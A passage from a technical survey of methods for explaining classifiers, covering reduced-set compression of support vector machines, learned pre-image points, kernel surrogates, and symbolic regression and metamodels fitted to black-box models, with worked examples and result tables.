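Both squared distances contain ‖x‖², which cancels. What remains is linear in x, so the boundary is flat, whereas the boundary from one Gaussian term can only be a sphere. If the two weights are equal in size, the policy becomes "approve applicants who are closer to z₁ than to z₂". A loan officer could apply it by comparing each application with two sample applications.

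### Burges's reduced-set procedure

Burges's patent, *Method and apparatus for improving the efficiency of support vector machines*, describes how to find such points for a trained machine with weight vector Ψ. The procedure below includes refinements from later work.

1. Fit one term. Find the z₁ and β₁ for which β₁Φ(z₁) comes closest to Ψ, and repeat the search from several random starts.
2. Subtract it. The remainder Ψ − β₁Φ(z₁) is again a weighted sum of images, with z₁ as an extra point of weight −β₁.
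3. Fit the remainder with a second term, subtract that too, and continue until there are m terms.
4. Refit all m weights with the points held fixed.
5. Move all the points and weights together to shrink the residual further. Burges found that this often halves the squared residual.
6. Test the result. If the loss is too large, add terms. If it is small, try fewer.

Step 4 needs only linear algebra. The best weights solve the m equations Σₛ βₛk(zₛ, zᵣ) = h(zᵣ), one for each point zᵣ, where h is the classifier's score without b. The surrogate therefore gives exactly the classifier's score at each zᵣ. Step 5 takes the most computation. In *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, Burges and Schölkopf had to adjust about 50,000 numbers at once.

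Suppose a classifier has four support vectors on a line, with weight +1 at 0 and 1 and weight −1 at 4 and 5, and uses the kernel exp(−(x − z)²/2). The best single term lies at 0.49 with weight 1.76 and keeps 48.5% of ‖Ψ‖². After subtracting it, the best term for the remainder lies at 4.50 with weight −1.76, and the two terms together keep 97.1%. With b = 0, the full classifier is positive below 2.5. The first term alone labels every input positive, but the pair puts the boundary at 2.50, almost exactly matching the full classifier.

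Some support vector machines can be reduced without loss. For the kernel (xᵀz)², the eigenvectors that gave the best single term also give the whole reduced set, which never has more points than there are input features. A classifier with this kernel that uses only income and repayments therefore needs at most two points, however many support vectors it has. *Exact Simplification of Support Vector Solutions* (Downs, Gates and Masters, 2001) removes a support vector when its image in feature space is a weighted sum of the others' images, and leaves the solution otherwise unchanged. This removed some support vectors in most of the paper's benchmark datasets. With the kernel (1 + xᵀz)² and two inputs, the feature space has six dimensions, so six support vectors are always enough. With a Gaussian kernel, the images of distinct points are never linearly dependent, so every reduction of this kind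 introduces some error.

### How far reduced sets compress a classifier

Nguyen and Ho (2005), in *An Efficient Method for Simplifying Support Vector Machines*, work in the opposite direction from Burges. They start with all the support vectors and repeatedly replace the two nearest ones of the same class with a single new point. For a Gaussian kernel, the new point lies on the segment between the old ones, so the search involves one variable instead of hundreds. This search has a unique maximum when the two points are close, but not when they are far apart, because their bumps then have two separate peaks. Nguyen and Ho's claim that the maximum is always unique can therefore fail late in the process, when only distant points remain.

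*Support Vector Number Reduction* (Jung and Kim, 2013) surveys the field and compares three ways to shrink a trained support vector machine. The fit-and-subtract procedure did best on all three test problems. Two were to recognise pedestrians in small images, each using a different set of image features, and the third was to tell headlamps, tail lamps and street lamps apart at night.

| Classifier | Vectors before | Vectors after | Error before | Error after |
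|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 or not (Burges) | 1,273 | 127 | 0.19% | 0.20% |
| Ten digits (Burges and Schölkopf) | 44,444 | 890 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Ten postal digits (Nguyen and Ho) | 4,538 | 270 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| Pedestrians, gradient features (Jung and Kim) | 4,947 | 21 | 6.45% | 6.45% |
| Pedestrians, Gabor features (Jung and Kim) | 3,253 | about 249 | 10.26% | 10.26% |
| Lamps at night (Jung and Kim) | 8,301 | about 2,050 | 26.67% | 26.67% |

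The aim in every case was speed, since a machine with fifty times fewer vectors runs about fifty times faster. The vectors don't need to be readable for that. The 21 pedestrian vectors, for example, have 3,960 entries each, or more than 83,000 numbers in total.

The errors in the table are measured against the true labels, but they also limit how often the smaller machine can disagree with the original. With two classes, the machines disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. For the digit 0, this means fidelity is at least 99.6%, but a function that always answered "not 0" would agree about 90% of the time. For the 21 pedestrian vectors, the two error rates are identical but guarantee a fidelity of only 87.1%.

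The experiment by Burges and Schölkopf also shows that the feature-space residual is only weakly related to the labels. For the first five digits, their search reduced the squared distance to Ψ by a factor of only 2.4 on average, yet the error barely rose. This is partly because they reset b on the training data, which cut test errors for the digit 1 from 24 to 12.

In Nguyen and Ho's tests, merging alone reduced the postal classifiers to 270 vectors, with 147 errors on 2,007 test images. Step 5, which adjusts all the points and weights together, cut the errors to 95, compared with 88 for the original classifiers. Their merged points still look like digits because each comes from similar images of one class, whereas Burges's procedure builds each point from all the support vectors. The number of points needed also varies with the task, with 6 for recognising a 1 and 43 for recognising an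 8.

### Learning the points from labelled examples

Huusari, Bhadra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning primal-dual sparse kernel machines*, do without the support vector machine and learn a few points directly from the training data. Their sparse pre-image kernel machine minimises

L(g, y) + λ₁·Σ‖zᵣ‖₁ + λ₂·‖β‖

over the points zᵣ and the weights β. Here L measures the misfit between the scores and the true labels y, and ‖zᵣ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of zᵣ. This penalty charges a small entry at the same rate as a large one, so the cheapest solution often sets small entries to exactly zero. (In their experiments, Huusari and colleagues put a cap on the sum instead, which has the same effect.) The last term keeps the weights small and, in one version, can remove whole points.

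The algorithm starts from random points and guessed weights, such as one positive and one negative. It moves the points by gradient descent with the weights fixed, then refits the weights with the points fixed. Since the result depends on where it starts, Huusari and colleagues tried five random starts for each classifier.

With a Gaussian kernel, they also replace k, which ranges from 0 to 1, with 2k − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1. They do this because their function has no constant b, and without one a single Gaussian term gives every input the same label. After rescaling, one term with weight β equals 2β·k(z, x) − β, which is an ordinary Gaussian term with b determined by the weight. If β is positive, the positive region is the ball where k is above one half, with radius √(c·ln 2).

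The method can move this ball but not resize it. Huusari and colleagues set the kernel width from the mean distance between training inputs, which makes the radius 1.18 times that distance. A ball of this size around a typical training input would contain most of the data. To separate two classes of similar size, z probably has to lie well away from the middle of the data, where it's less likely to resemble a real case.

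The table gives the test accuracies on four datasets, alongside those of a support vector machine and the lasso, which fits a weighted sum of the features with few non-zero weights. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the range in which the agreement between the one-point function and the support vector machine must lie.

| Dataset | One point | Five points | Support vector machine (support vectors) | Lasso | Possible agreement, one point |
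|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% (67) | 96.9% | 95.9% to 99.7% |
| Early diabetes | 89.1% | 87.5% | 91.2% (98) | 89.5% | 80.3% to 97.9% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 86.6% | 88.9% | 90.6% (65) | 83.8% | 77.2% to 96.0% |
| QSAR (does a chemical biodegrade?) | 65.6% | 83.0% | 83.9% (187) | 83.8% | 49.5% to 81.7% |

On the first three datasets, the accuracy with one pre-image is within four percentage points of that of a support vector machine with 65 or more support vectors. On QSAR, one or two pre-images do about as well as always predicting the larger class, but five nearly match the full machine. On the diabetes data, accuracy falls as pre-images are added, although a larger set can always fit the training data at least as well. The search may have stopped at a worse solution, or the difference may be noise, since the result with five pre-images varied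 by 1.2 percentage points between runs.

The lasso results weaken the case for the kernel. A weighted sum of features does slightly better than a single kernel point on diabetes and much better on QSAR, where it also matches the full support vector machine. The kernel point has a clear lead only on ionosphere, where its accuracy varied by 5 percentage points. If a weighted sum of a few features does as well, most readers would probably find it easier to use than a point and a distance.

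Huusari and colleagues also compared their learned points with MMD-critic, a method that picks typical examples from the training data. Five such examples gave 93.9%, 77.2%, 78.6% and 61.2% on the four datasets, well below the results for five learned points on all but the first. MMD-critic chooses examples to represent the data, not to separate the classes, so this comparison overstates how much is lost by using only real cases. With a cubic polynomial kernel, five learned points reached 87.9% on diabetes, against 95.4% for a support vector machine with 74 support vectors. Huusari and colleagues call the polynomial results very similar to the Gaussian ones, but this gap is twice as wide as the one with the Gaussian kernel.

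They tested the sparsity penalty on artificial data in which 90% of the features were noise. With two points, accuracy peaked when 80% to 90% of the entries were zero, close to the true share of noise features. A zero entry doesn't normally remove a feature from a Gaussian kernel. But when two points have equal and opposite weights, the squared feature cancels in the comparison of distances, so a feature with a zero in both points has no effect on the label. On Gisette, a real dataset with 5,000 features, two points were too few at any level of sparsity.

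Handwritten digits show the cost of readability more plainly. Huusari and colleagues used 6,000 images for training and validation and 10,000 for testing.

| Method | Points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | over 2,000 | about 95% |
| Two points for each of the 45 pairs of digits | 90 | about 90% |
| Ten points shared by all the digits | 10 | about 80% |

The ten shared points look like prototypes of the ten digits, and anyone can understand them at a glance. The points for a pair of digits show what distinguishes one from the other, but a reader would need to combine 45 such comparisons to predict one label.

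### From true labels to a black box

All of these percentages measure accuracy rather than fidelity, because the method learns from true labels and does not use the support vector machine. On the diabetes data, the one-point function could classify almost a fifth of the patients differently from the support vector machine.

To turn the method into an explanation of a black box f, one would replace the labels y with the outputs of f. This is an adaptation that Huusari and colleagues did not test. The steps would be:

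1. Choose reference inputs that suit the claim. They need no true labels, so an auditor can generate as many as the black box will answer.
2. Record f's score on each one, or its label if it reveals no score.
3. Run the alternating updates with these outputs as the target. Squared error suits scores. For labels, one can keep the loss that Huusari and colleagues used for classification, which rewards scores that point in the same direction as the labels and ignores their overall size.
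4. Measure fidelity on new inputs, and add points until it is high enough.

The adapted method fits the black box's outputs on the inputs that matter, rather than a vector in feature space. It could therefore find a point like −3 in the earlier example, which gave nearly perfect labels despite its large residual.

Some indirect evidence suggests that using a few pre-images would work. *Compressed Support Vector Machines* (2015) describes learning a few artificial support vectors to match the decision boundary of an existing machine. On eight datasets, the compressed machine had comparable accuracy and was up to several orders of magnitude smaller. However, the original model was itself a kernel machine. Fitting scores is also a regression problem, and in three regression experiments by Huusari and colleagues, the error approached that of a full kernel model as the number of points grew. A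 random forest's score changes in jumps, so it would probably need more points than a smooth function.

### Kernel surrogates for classifiers of any kind

A different way to reach a black box that isn't a kernel machine is to build a full kernel surrogate for it first,

s(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x),

with one term for each training input xᵢ, and then to compress s. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, give a reason for choosing this form. They look for explanations that assign each training input a contribution to the score of a new input x, and they list properties that such contributions should have. For example, a training input that has no effect on its own score should have no effect on any other. They prove that contributions satisfy five of these properties only if they have the form αᵢk(xᵢ, x), a fixed importance times a similarity.

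A sixth property is that the contributions add up to f(x). This can hold exactly only if f is itself a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs. Otherwise, Tsai and colleagues fit s to the outputs of f by minimising

(1/n) Σ L(s(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖s‖²,

where ‖s‖ is the length of s in feature space. If L is half the squared error, the solution has αᵢ = (f(xᵢ) − s(xᵢ))/(nλ). A training input thus gets a large weight where the surrogate still misses the black box, which is an odd meaning for "importance".

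The kernel also affects what a reader can learn. For neural networks, Tsai and colleagues use kernels computed from the network's internals, such as the inner product of the activations just before the output, so two images can count as similar without looking alike. To test whether the contributions identify influential training data, they deleted the training inputs that supposedly lowered a prediction, retrained the network and measured how much the prediction rose. This score does not measure how closely s matches f. On handwritten digits, the score was 1.88 for weights from the fit above and 3.52 for weights accumulated during the network's training.

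With 12,000 training images, s has up to 12,000 terms, far too many to read. In *Observation-specific explanations through scattered data approximation*, Ghidini, Multerer and colleagues (2024) build the surrogate by adding training inputs one at a time. They choose each input to reduce the largest remaining error, and refit so that the surrogate matches the black box exactly at every chosen input. They stop at a tolerance ε, which guarantees an error of at most ε‖f‖ at all the data points, where ‖f‖ is the length of f in feature space.

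| Function to imitate | Data points | Points selected |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² + 1 | 1,000 | 36 |
| Ackley function (many local peaks and dips) | 1,000 | 370 |
| AdaBoost model of possum length | 101 | 20 |

Even the simple bowl in the first row takes 36 points, partly because the tolerance was very strict (0.001). A reader who only needs the right label could accept a much larger error and use fewer points. The guarantee covers only the data points unless f belongs to the kernel's function space. An AdaBoost model built from decision trees, as most are, doesn't belong to it, because its output has jumps and a sum of continuous kernel functions doesn't. The possum surrogate may therefore be much less accurate for an animal outside the dataset.

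If we fit s to the black box and then compress s to a few points g, the two errors can at most add up. For every input,

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − s(x)| + |s(x) − g(x)|,

because f − g is the sum of f − s and s − g. The same is true of rates of label disagreement: wherever f and g differ, s must differ from at least one of them. Suppose s agrees with the bank's classifier on 96% of new applications and g agrees with s on 95% of them. Then g agrees with the classifier on at least 91%. With two classes it can't agree on more than 99%, which happens if the errors cancel as often as possible.

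The bound adds root mean squared errors, not mean squared errors. Two stages with an MSE of 0.01 each have RMSEs of 0.1, which can add up to 0.2, giving a total MSE of 0.04. The bound also requires both stages to use the same reference inputs.

Fitting a few points directly to f skips the intermediate function s and may well be more faithful. Fitting in two stages, however, shows where fidelity is lost. If s matches f poorly, the kernel is unsuitable or there is too little data, and adding points to g won't help. If s matches f well but g is poor, adding points to g will help.

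### Keeping the whole kernel model

Two papers from 2025 try to express the model through its input features instead of changing the number of kernel terms. In *Interpretable Kernels*, Groenen and Greenacre (2025) look for one coefficient per feature, so that a weighted sum of the original features reproduces the kernel model's predictions. They show that an exact match on the training data is possible if there are at least as many features as training inputs and the inputs are linearly independent.

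This perfect agreement on the training data is no evidence that the kernel model is linear. With 255 features and 119 training inputs, a weighted sum has 255 unknown coefficients and only 119 equations to satisfy, so many weighted sums can reproduce any list of 119 numbers, even random ones. The method chooses among them with a penalty derived from the kernel. Groenen and Greenacre acknowledge that the equality doesn't carry over to new inputs. When they predicted the sugar content of apples from 255 measurements of light, the two versions had the same training error, but the original kernel model usually did better on new apples.

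If there are fewer features than training inputs, the method approximates the kernel and refits the coefficients to the true labels. Groenen and Greenacre tested this on data from 975 people, 662 of them with Crohn's disease. The features were the amounts of 48 groups of gut bacteria. These are the median error rates over 100 random splits.

| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 2.9% | 16.3% |
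| Linear version of the kernel model | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 16.9% | 20.6% |

The quality measure, "kernel accounted for", was 0.749, but it measures how well the method approximates the matrix of similarities, not the kernel model's predictions. The training errors imply that the linear version's predictions differ from the kernel model's on roughly 14% to 20% of the training samples. On new samples, the kernel model beats logistic regression by 4.3 percentage points, and the linear version beats it by only 0.6. The linear version's coefficients varied less between splits than those of logistic regression, so it may be a good linear model in its own right, but it describes the kernel model poorly.

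Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, preserve every label instead. Write the score of a Gaussian machine with b = 0 as f(x) = P(x) − N(x), where P adds up the terms of the positive support vectors and N those of the negative ones, both taken as positive numbers. The score is above zero exactly when P is larger than N, so the function

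c·ln P(x) − c·ln N(x)

has the same sign everywhere and draws the same boundary. (If b isn't zero, it joins P or N according to its sign.) Bley and colleagues show that this function is a small neural network. Its first layer has one linear unit for each pair of a positive and a negative support vector, and the unit compares the distances from x to the two, just as the two-point surrogate does. A smooth maximum over the positive support vectors and a smooth minimum over the negative ones then combine the units.

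The rewritten function has perfect label agreement but is no shorter. A machine with 200 support vectors in each class has 40,000 pairs, too many for a person to read. Bley and colleagues instead use the layers to divide the score for one input among its features, in proportion to how much each pair of support vectors matters for that input. This takes about as long as two evaluations of the classifier.

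To test the results, they removed features in order of their stated importance, filled in plausible values and recorded how soon the label flipped. Their method ranked first or second among six methods on eight of 11 datasets. Its advantage was greatest for strongly curved boundaries. On a set of breast ultrasound images, its area under the flipping curve (lower is better) was 0.04, against 0.19 for the next best method. On a nearly linear breast cancer classifier, almost all the methods scored the same. They also derived a similar network for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the closest training inputs.

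These explanations each cover a single input, but Bley and colleagues also collected them over 4,894 white wines to find general patterns in a classifier of wine quality. In wines with little chloride, a moderate amount of sugar counted most in favour of high quality, while in wines with a lot of chloride, more sugar always counted against it. A two-point surrogate with a flat boundary couldn't express that interaction, but a person could use its two points to work out the label of a new wine, which the collected plots don't allow.

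## Explanations written as one mathematical formula

A kernel surrogate, even one with a single Gaussian term, is a formula whose form is chosen in advance, so fitting changes only its numbers. Symbolic regression also searches over the form, so the result may contain a ratio, a square root or a sine if that helps it match the classifier. For the loan classifier, it might return "income ÷ repayments − 4", which a loan officer would recognise at once.

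### The search over expression trees

The search represents each formula as a tree. The leaves are input variables or constants, and the other nodes are operations such as addition or multiplication (*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, 2026). The tree for income − 3 × repayments has a minus sign at the top, with "income" on one side and a multiplication sign on the other, with 3 and "repayments" below it.

Most programs search by imitating evolution:

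1. Generate a population of random trees and compare each one's outputs with the classifier's scores on the reference inputs.
2. Keep the better trees and alter them. A mutation replaces a random part of a tree with something new, and a crossover swaps parts between two trees.
3. Simplify the results and tune their constants numerically.
4. Repeat for many generations.

A tree's fitness is its error plus a penalty for each node, which is again the objective L + λ·Ω. The program also keeps the best formula it has found at each size. It outputs these formulas, except any that a shorter one beats.

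The list may not contain the best formulas. With four operators and three kinds of leaf (two inputs and a constant), there are 864 trees with five nodes and about 3 × 10¹⁵ with 21 nodes. Finding the best formula is NP-hard, as *ECSEL* (2026) notes, so no known fast method always succeeds.

*ECSEL* fits a formula to the true labels and uses it as the classifier. Its formulas are signomials, which are sums of terms such as 2.1·income^1.5·repayments^(−0.8). This approach is called transparent box design. A surrogate is instead fitted to an existing classifier's outputs.

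### Symbolic metamodels

An evolutionary search jumps from one form to another. Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, wanted to use gradient descent, which needs a family of functions that changes smoothly from one form into another. They chose the Meijer G-functions:

G(x) = (1/2πi) ∫ [∏Γ(bⱼ − s) · ∏Γ(1 − aⱼ + s)] / [∏Γ(1 − bⱼ + s) · ∏Γ(aⱼ − s)] · xˢ ds.

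Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The integral runs along a path in the complex plane. Four whole numbers, m, n, p and q, set how many gamma functions go into each product. The adjustable parameters are the real numbers aⱼ and bⱼ.

The simplest useful case has a single gamma function, Γ(b − s). It becomes infinite at s = b, b + 1, b + 2 and so on, and the integral equals the sum of the contributions from these points:

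x^b − x^(b+1) + x^(b+2)/2! − … = x^b·e^(−x).

This is e^(−x) at b = 0 and x·e^(−x) at b = 1. Gradient descent can move b continuously between 0 and 1. Other choices of m, n, p and q give families that contain log(1 + x), the cosine, the arctangent and many less familiar functions.

A G-function takes one input. To handle several inputs, Alaa and van der Schaar start from Kolmogorov's superposition theorem. By this theorem, sums and compositions of one-variable functions can express any continuous function of several variables. In practice they use a simpler form with one G-function for each feature and one for each product of two features, so five features need 15 G-functions and ten need 55.

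The algorithm draws inputs uniformly, with every feature between 0 and 1, queries the black box and fits a function by minimising the squared error. Uniform sampling has the same drawback as a grid. The user decides in advance which expressions are acceptable, such as polynomials or closed forms. If the fitted function isn't one of them, the algorithm looks for an acceptable one with slightly different parameters. If it finds none, it substitutes a polynomial approximation.

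Alaa and van der Schaar first tested the method on four known functions of one variable.

| True function | Closed-form metamodel | R² | R² of symbolic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−3x) | x^0.000004·e^(−2.99x) | 0.999 | 0.970 |
| x/(x + 1)² | x/(x + 1)² | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| sin(x) | 1.4x^1.12 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| J₀(10√x), a Bessel function | I₀.₀₀₀₃(10i√x) | 0.999 | 0.116 |

The first metamodel belongs to the family x^b·e^(−x), with x rescaled and b almost zero. The third must contain a misprint, because 1.4x^1.12 is 1.4 at x = 1, where the sine is 0.84. The comparison is a little unfair to symbolic regression, which returned only polynomials and a ratio of polynomials, so its building blocks probably didn't include exponentials or Bessel functions.

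Alaa and van der Schaar applied their method to breast cancer, where American guidelines require prognostic models to be transparent equations. They trained XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, to predict death within five years from five features of 2,000 British patients. Its AUC was 0.833, against 0.762 for PREDICT, the equation that doctors commonly use. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived.) They then fitted metamodels to both and compared which features mattered most in each. The comparison suggested that PREDICT gives some features too much weight and others too little. However, the paper gives no fidelity score for the formula that would replace XGBoost, so a doctor who used the formula couldn't assume that it kept all of XGBoost's advantage over PREDICT.

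### Do the formulas help a reader?

The Bessel function in the table shows the weakness of the approach. The metamodel is almost exactly right, but it expresses an ordinary real-valued curve as a modified Bessel function of an imaginary number. In one of the published reviews of *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, the reviewer objected that it was hard to see how "combinations of Bessel functions and alike will help most practitioners". The reviewer also asked for a systematic way to set the formula's complexity, perhaps by tracing the Pareto front. After the reply, the reviewer raised the paper's score but still had some reservations about whether people could interpret such functions.

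Later work dealt with length first. Crabbe, Zame and colleagues (2020), in *Learning outside the Black-Box*, introduced symbolic pursuit, which builds the surrogate one term at a time:

g(x) = w₁G₁(v₁ᵀx) + w₂G₂(v₂ᵀx) + …

Each term applies one G-function to one weighted sum of the features. The algorithm fits each new term to the remaining error, readjusts the earlier terms and stops when the error is small enough. For each term, it tries five settings of the G-function's m, n, p and q. Crabbe and colleagues prove that these five settings cover powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines, cosines and several other families.

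They tested the method on neural networks and support vector machines trained on five regression datasets, with five random splits each. The surrogates' mean R² against the black box ranged from 0.904 to 0.988. Of the 50 surrogates, 15 had one term, 21 had two, 12 had three and two had five. Every term has a weight for every feature, though, so the formulas are longer than these counts suggest. The surrogates also lost some accuracy. For concrete strength, they had an R² of 0.971 against the support vector machines, but their R² against the true values was 0.623, compared with 0.676 for the support vector machines.

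Crabbe and colleagues admit that their terms often involve unfamiliar functions. In their example, a two-term surrogate for a network that rates wine, neither function had a familiar expression. They therefore expand the formula around one wine as a Taylor series. The first-order part gave the most weight to alcohol, sulphates and acidity (pH), and the second-order part showed which features interact. The expansion is useful but holds only near that wine, so it is a local surrogate. They also suggest a penalty that pushes the parameters towards values at which gamma functions cancel, leaving a simpler function.

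In *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023) replaced G-functions with a cubic polynomial, an exponential, a sine, a logarithm and a simple fraction, each with adjustable constants. These functions sit on the edges of a three-layer tree, with the features at the bottom, a few sums in the middle and a total at the top. An evolutionary search chooses the edges and the type of function on each, and gradient descent adjusts the constants. The fitness score used in the search can include a penalty for each edge. Abroshan et al. compared the four methods on functions of two variables.

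| True function | Primitive functions, R² | Symbolic pursuit, R² | Symbolic metamodel, R² | Symbolic regression, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−3x₀ + x₁) | **0.996** | 0.958 | 0.273 | 0.658 |
| sin(x₀x₁) | 0.962 | 0.978 | −2.039 | **0.988** |
| x₀x₁/(x₀² + x₁) | **0.895** | 0.878 | −5.461 | 0.256 |
| sinc(x₀² + x₁) | **0.952** | 0.937 | −0.263 | 0.886 |

The symbolic metamodel's result for sin(x₀x₁) is surprising. The metamodel's form includes a G-function of the product x₀x₁, and sine is a G-function, so it can represent sin(x₀x₁) exactly. Gradient descent must have failed to find that solution.

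The formula for the first function was

0.854·exp(−2.438·sin(1.371x₀ − 0.0318) + 0.684x₁/(0.016x₁² + 0.204x₁ + 0.426)).

Abroshan and colleagues count this as identifying the right form, because the outer function is an exponential. The formula uses only familiar functions, but it has 26 nodes, while the true function has six. A reader would also conclude from the sine that the black box's output oscillates with x₀, when the sine only approximates a straight line over the range from 0 to 1. Replacing Bessel functions with familiar ones makes a formula easier to calculate by hand, but doesn't ensure that it is the simplest description of the black box.

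The new method was also faster. It explained a network trained on yacht data in 45 minutes, while symbolic pursuit took 215 minutes because a single evaluation of a G-function can take several seconds. Fidelity was similar, with an R² of 0.993 for the new method and 0.978 for symbolic pursuit.

Abroshan and colleagues also claim that symbolic pursuit can't represent the product x₁x₂. This is doubtful, since

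x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²,

and each square is a function of one weighted sum. Symbolic pursuit sets negative sums to zero, so it needs separate terms for x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, or three terms in all. The real problem is that hardly anybody who saw those three terms would recognise a product.

### Many scores, the same decisions

These methods all try to match the black box's numerical output, which is more than explaining a classifier's decisions requires. If φ is any increasing function, then f(x) is above a threshold t exactly when φ(f(x)) is above φ(t), so f with threshold t and φ(f) with threshold φ(t) give identical decisions. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, points out that a neural network may therefore base its decisions on a short formula g but compute f = φ(g), where φ is an arbitrary result of training that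 no short formula can express. A search that tries to match f then has to describe φ as well as g.

Suppose a classifier computes the score f = tanh(5(x² + y² − 1)) and assigns a positive label when f > 0. The function g = x² + y² with a threshold of 1 gives the same labels. But g approximates f poorly. At (1, 1), for example, f is almost exactly 1 and g is 2.

Gradients remove the difference. By the chain rule,

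∇f = φ′(g)·∇g.

Where φ′(g) is positive, it changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. Dividing each gradient by its own length cancels it:

∇f/‖∇f‖ = φ′(g)∇g / (φ′(g)‖∇g‖) = ∇g/‖∇g‖.

In the example, φ′(g) = 5(1 − f²) and ∇g = (2x, 2y).

| Input | ∇g | ∇f | Either gradient divided by its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.0066, 0.0088) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
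| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0.0018, 0.0018) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The converse also holds if the directions match everywhere. A curve on which g is constant runs at right angles to ∇g, and therefore to ∇f, so f is constant along it too. Since f also rises whenever g does, f is an increasing function of g.

Wetzel proves this for a bounded region without holes, but the proof also requires the inputs that share any given value of g to form a connected set. If g has two separate hills, f could be g with one hill stretched upwards. The gradients of f and g would still point in the same directions, but a single threshold on f would cut the two hills at different values of g.

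In Wetzel's method, a program called PySR searches for the formula whose normalised gradients are closest to the network's in mean squared distance. This distance equals 2 − 2·cos θ averaged over the inputs, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. It is 0 if they always point the same way and 4 if they always point in opposite directions. Adding a constant to the formula doesn't change its gradients, so the search uses no nodes on the threshold, which is a single number fitted afterwards.

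The method needs gradients, which a black box that returns only labels doesn't provide. It also can't explain a random forest, because the forest's score is flat except where it jumps.

### What the gradient search recovered

Wetzel tested the method on six artificial problems, each with 10,000 points that a known formula sorts into two classes. A network with two layers of 1,000 neurons learned the classes, and PySR then searched expression trees of up to 30 nodes. For comparison, Wetzel ran PySR directly on the labels.

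| Rule for the positive class | Formula from the network's gradients | Direct search on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² > 1 | Correct | Correct |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² > 5 | 0.712x₁ + x₂ | Failed |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) > 1 | Correct | Correct |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ > 1 | Equivalent to the rule, with 3.125 for π | Correct |
| x₁·exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) > 1/5 | Correct, with 0.479 for ½ | Failed |
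| x₁x₂/((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) > 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) | Failed |

The second result, the linear formula 0.712x₁ + x₂, works only if its value has the same sign for all the data. Wetzel squares the formula and rescales it to get x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is close to the true expression. (The linear formula appears in the paper with a minus sign, but this step requires a plus.) However, squaring is an increasing function only for positive numbers. The input (−3, −3) belongs to the positive class, but its value under the linear formula is about −5, far below any threshold that suits positive inputs.

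The fifth result would have been hard to pick out without knowing the answer. The right formula is often where the error falls most steeply as size increases, but here the error barely changed around it.

Wetzel treats the sixth result as a failure because the formula contains a subtraction where the rule has a division. But a ratio of positive numbers is above 1 exactly when the numerator exceeds the denominator, so the formula with a threshold of 0 gives the same decisions as the rule wherever the ratio is defined. Wetzel suggests that the search found a Taylor approximation of the division. A simpler explanation is that the network was trained only on labels, which are the same for the ratio and the difference. The result also shows that matching gradients everywhere is still stricter than matching decisions, because it requires the two functions to agree at every possible threshold, while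 a classifier uses only one.

A seventh problem shows why a formula fitted to labels may not explain the network. In the positive class, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1, and in the other class both were below 1. The direct search returned x₁x₂ alone, which is enough to separate the classes. The gradient search returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which correlated very strongly with the network's score, while either product alone correlated only weakly. Both formulas can classify the data perfectly, but they disagree when x₁x₂ is 1.5 and x₃x₄ is 0.2, because the first product is above its threshold of 1 while the sum is below its threshold of 2. The income and rent example had the same problem, but here the gradients show which quantity the network uses.

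The same search works on neurons inside a network. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, trained networks to judge, for example, whether two measurements came from the same moving particle. A network can do this by computing something that stays constant along the particle's path, such as its energy. In one experiment the energy was ½v² + ½x² + e^(x+1). The search returned v² + x² + e^(x+1.684), which is nearly equal to twice the energy, v² + x² + e^(x+1.693). All 12 formulas in the paper match a known quantity apart from sign, scale and small errors in the constants. Each of those quantities has a short formula, but what a classifier of loan applicants computes may not have one.

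### How size and fidelity vary together

In a particle collider, a quark or a gluon produces a spray of particles called a jet, and classifiers try to tell which of the two produced it. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) trained a small network on one feature, the number n of particles in the jet, and used PySR to find formulas that imitate the network's estimated probability that a quark produced the jet. The paper lists these formulas by size, and the list is unusually complete. The last column below, calculated from the printed formulas, shows which jets score above 0.5.

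| Nodes | Formula | Loss against the network | AUC | Labelled "quark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.5 | None |
| 3 | 17.7/n | 0.029 | 0.839 | Up to 35 particles |
| 4 | tanh(22.3/n) | 0.0169 | 0.839 | Up to 40 |
| 5 | tanh(850.9/n²) | 0.0009 | 0.839 | Up to 39 |
| 9 | 0.94·tanh(21036·(0.005 + 1/n)³) | 0.00004 | 0.839 | Up to about 39 |

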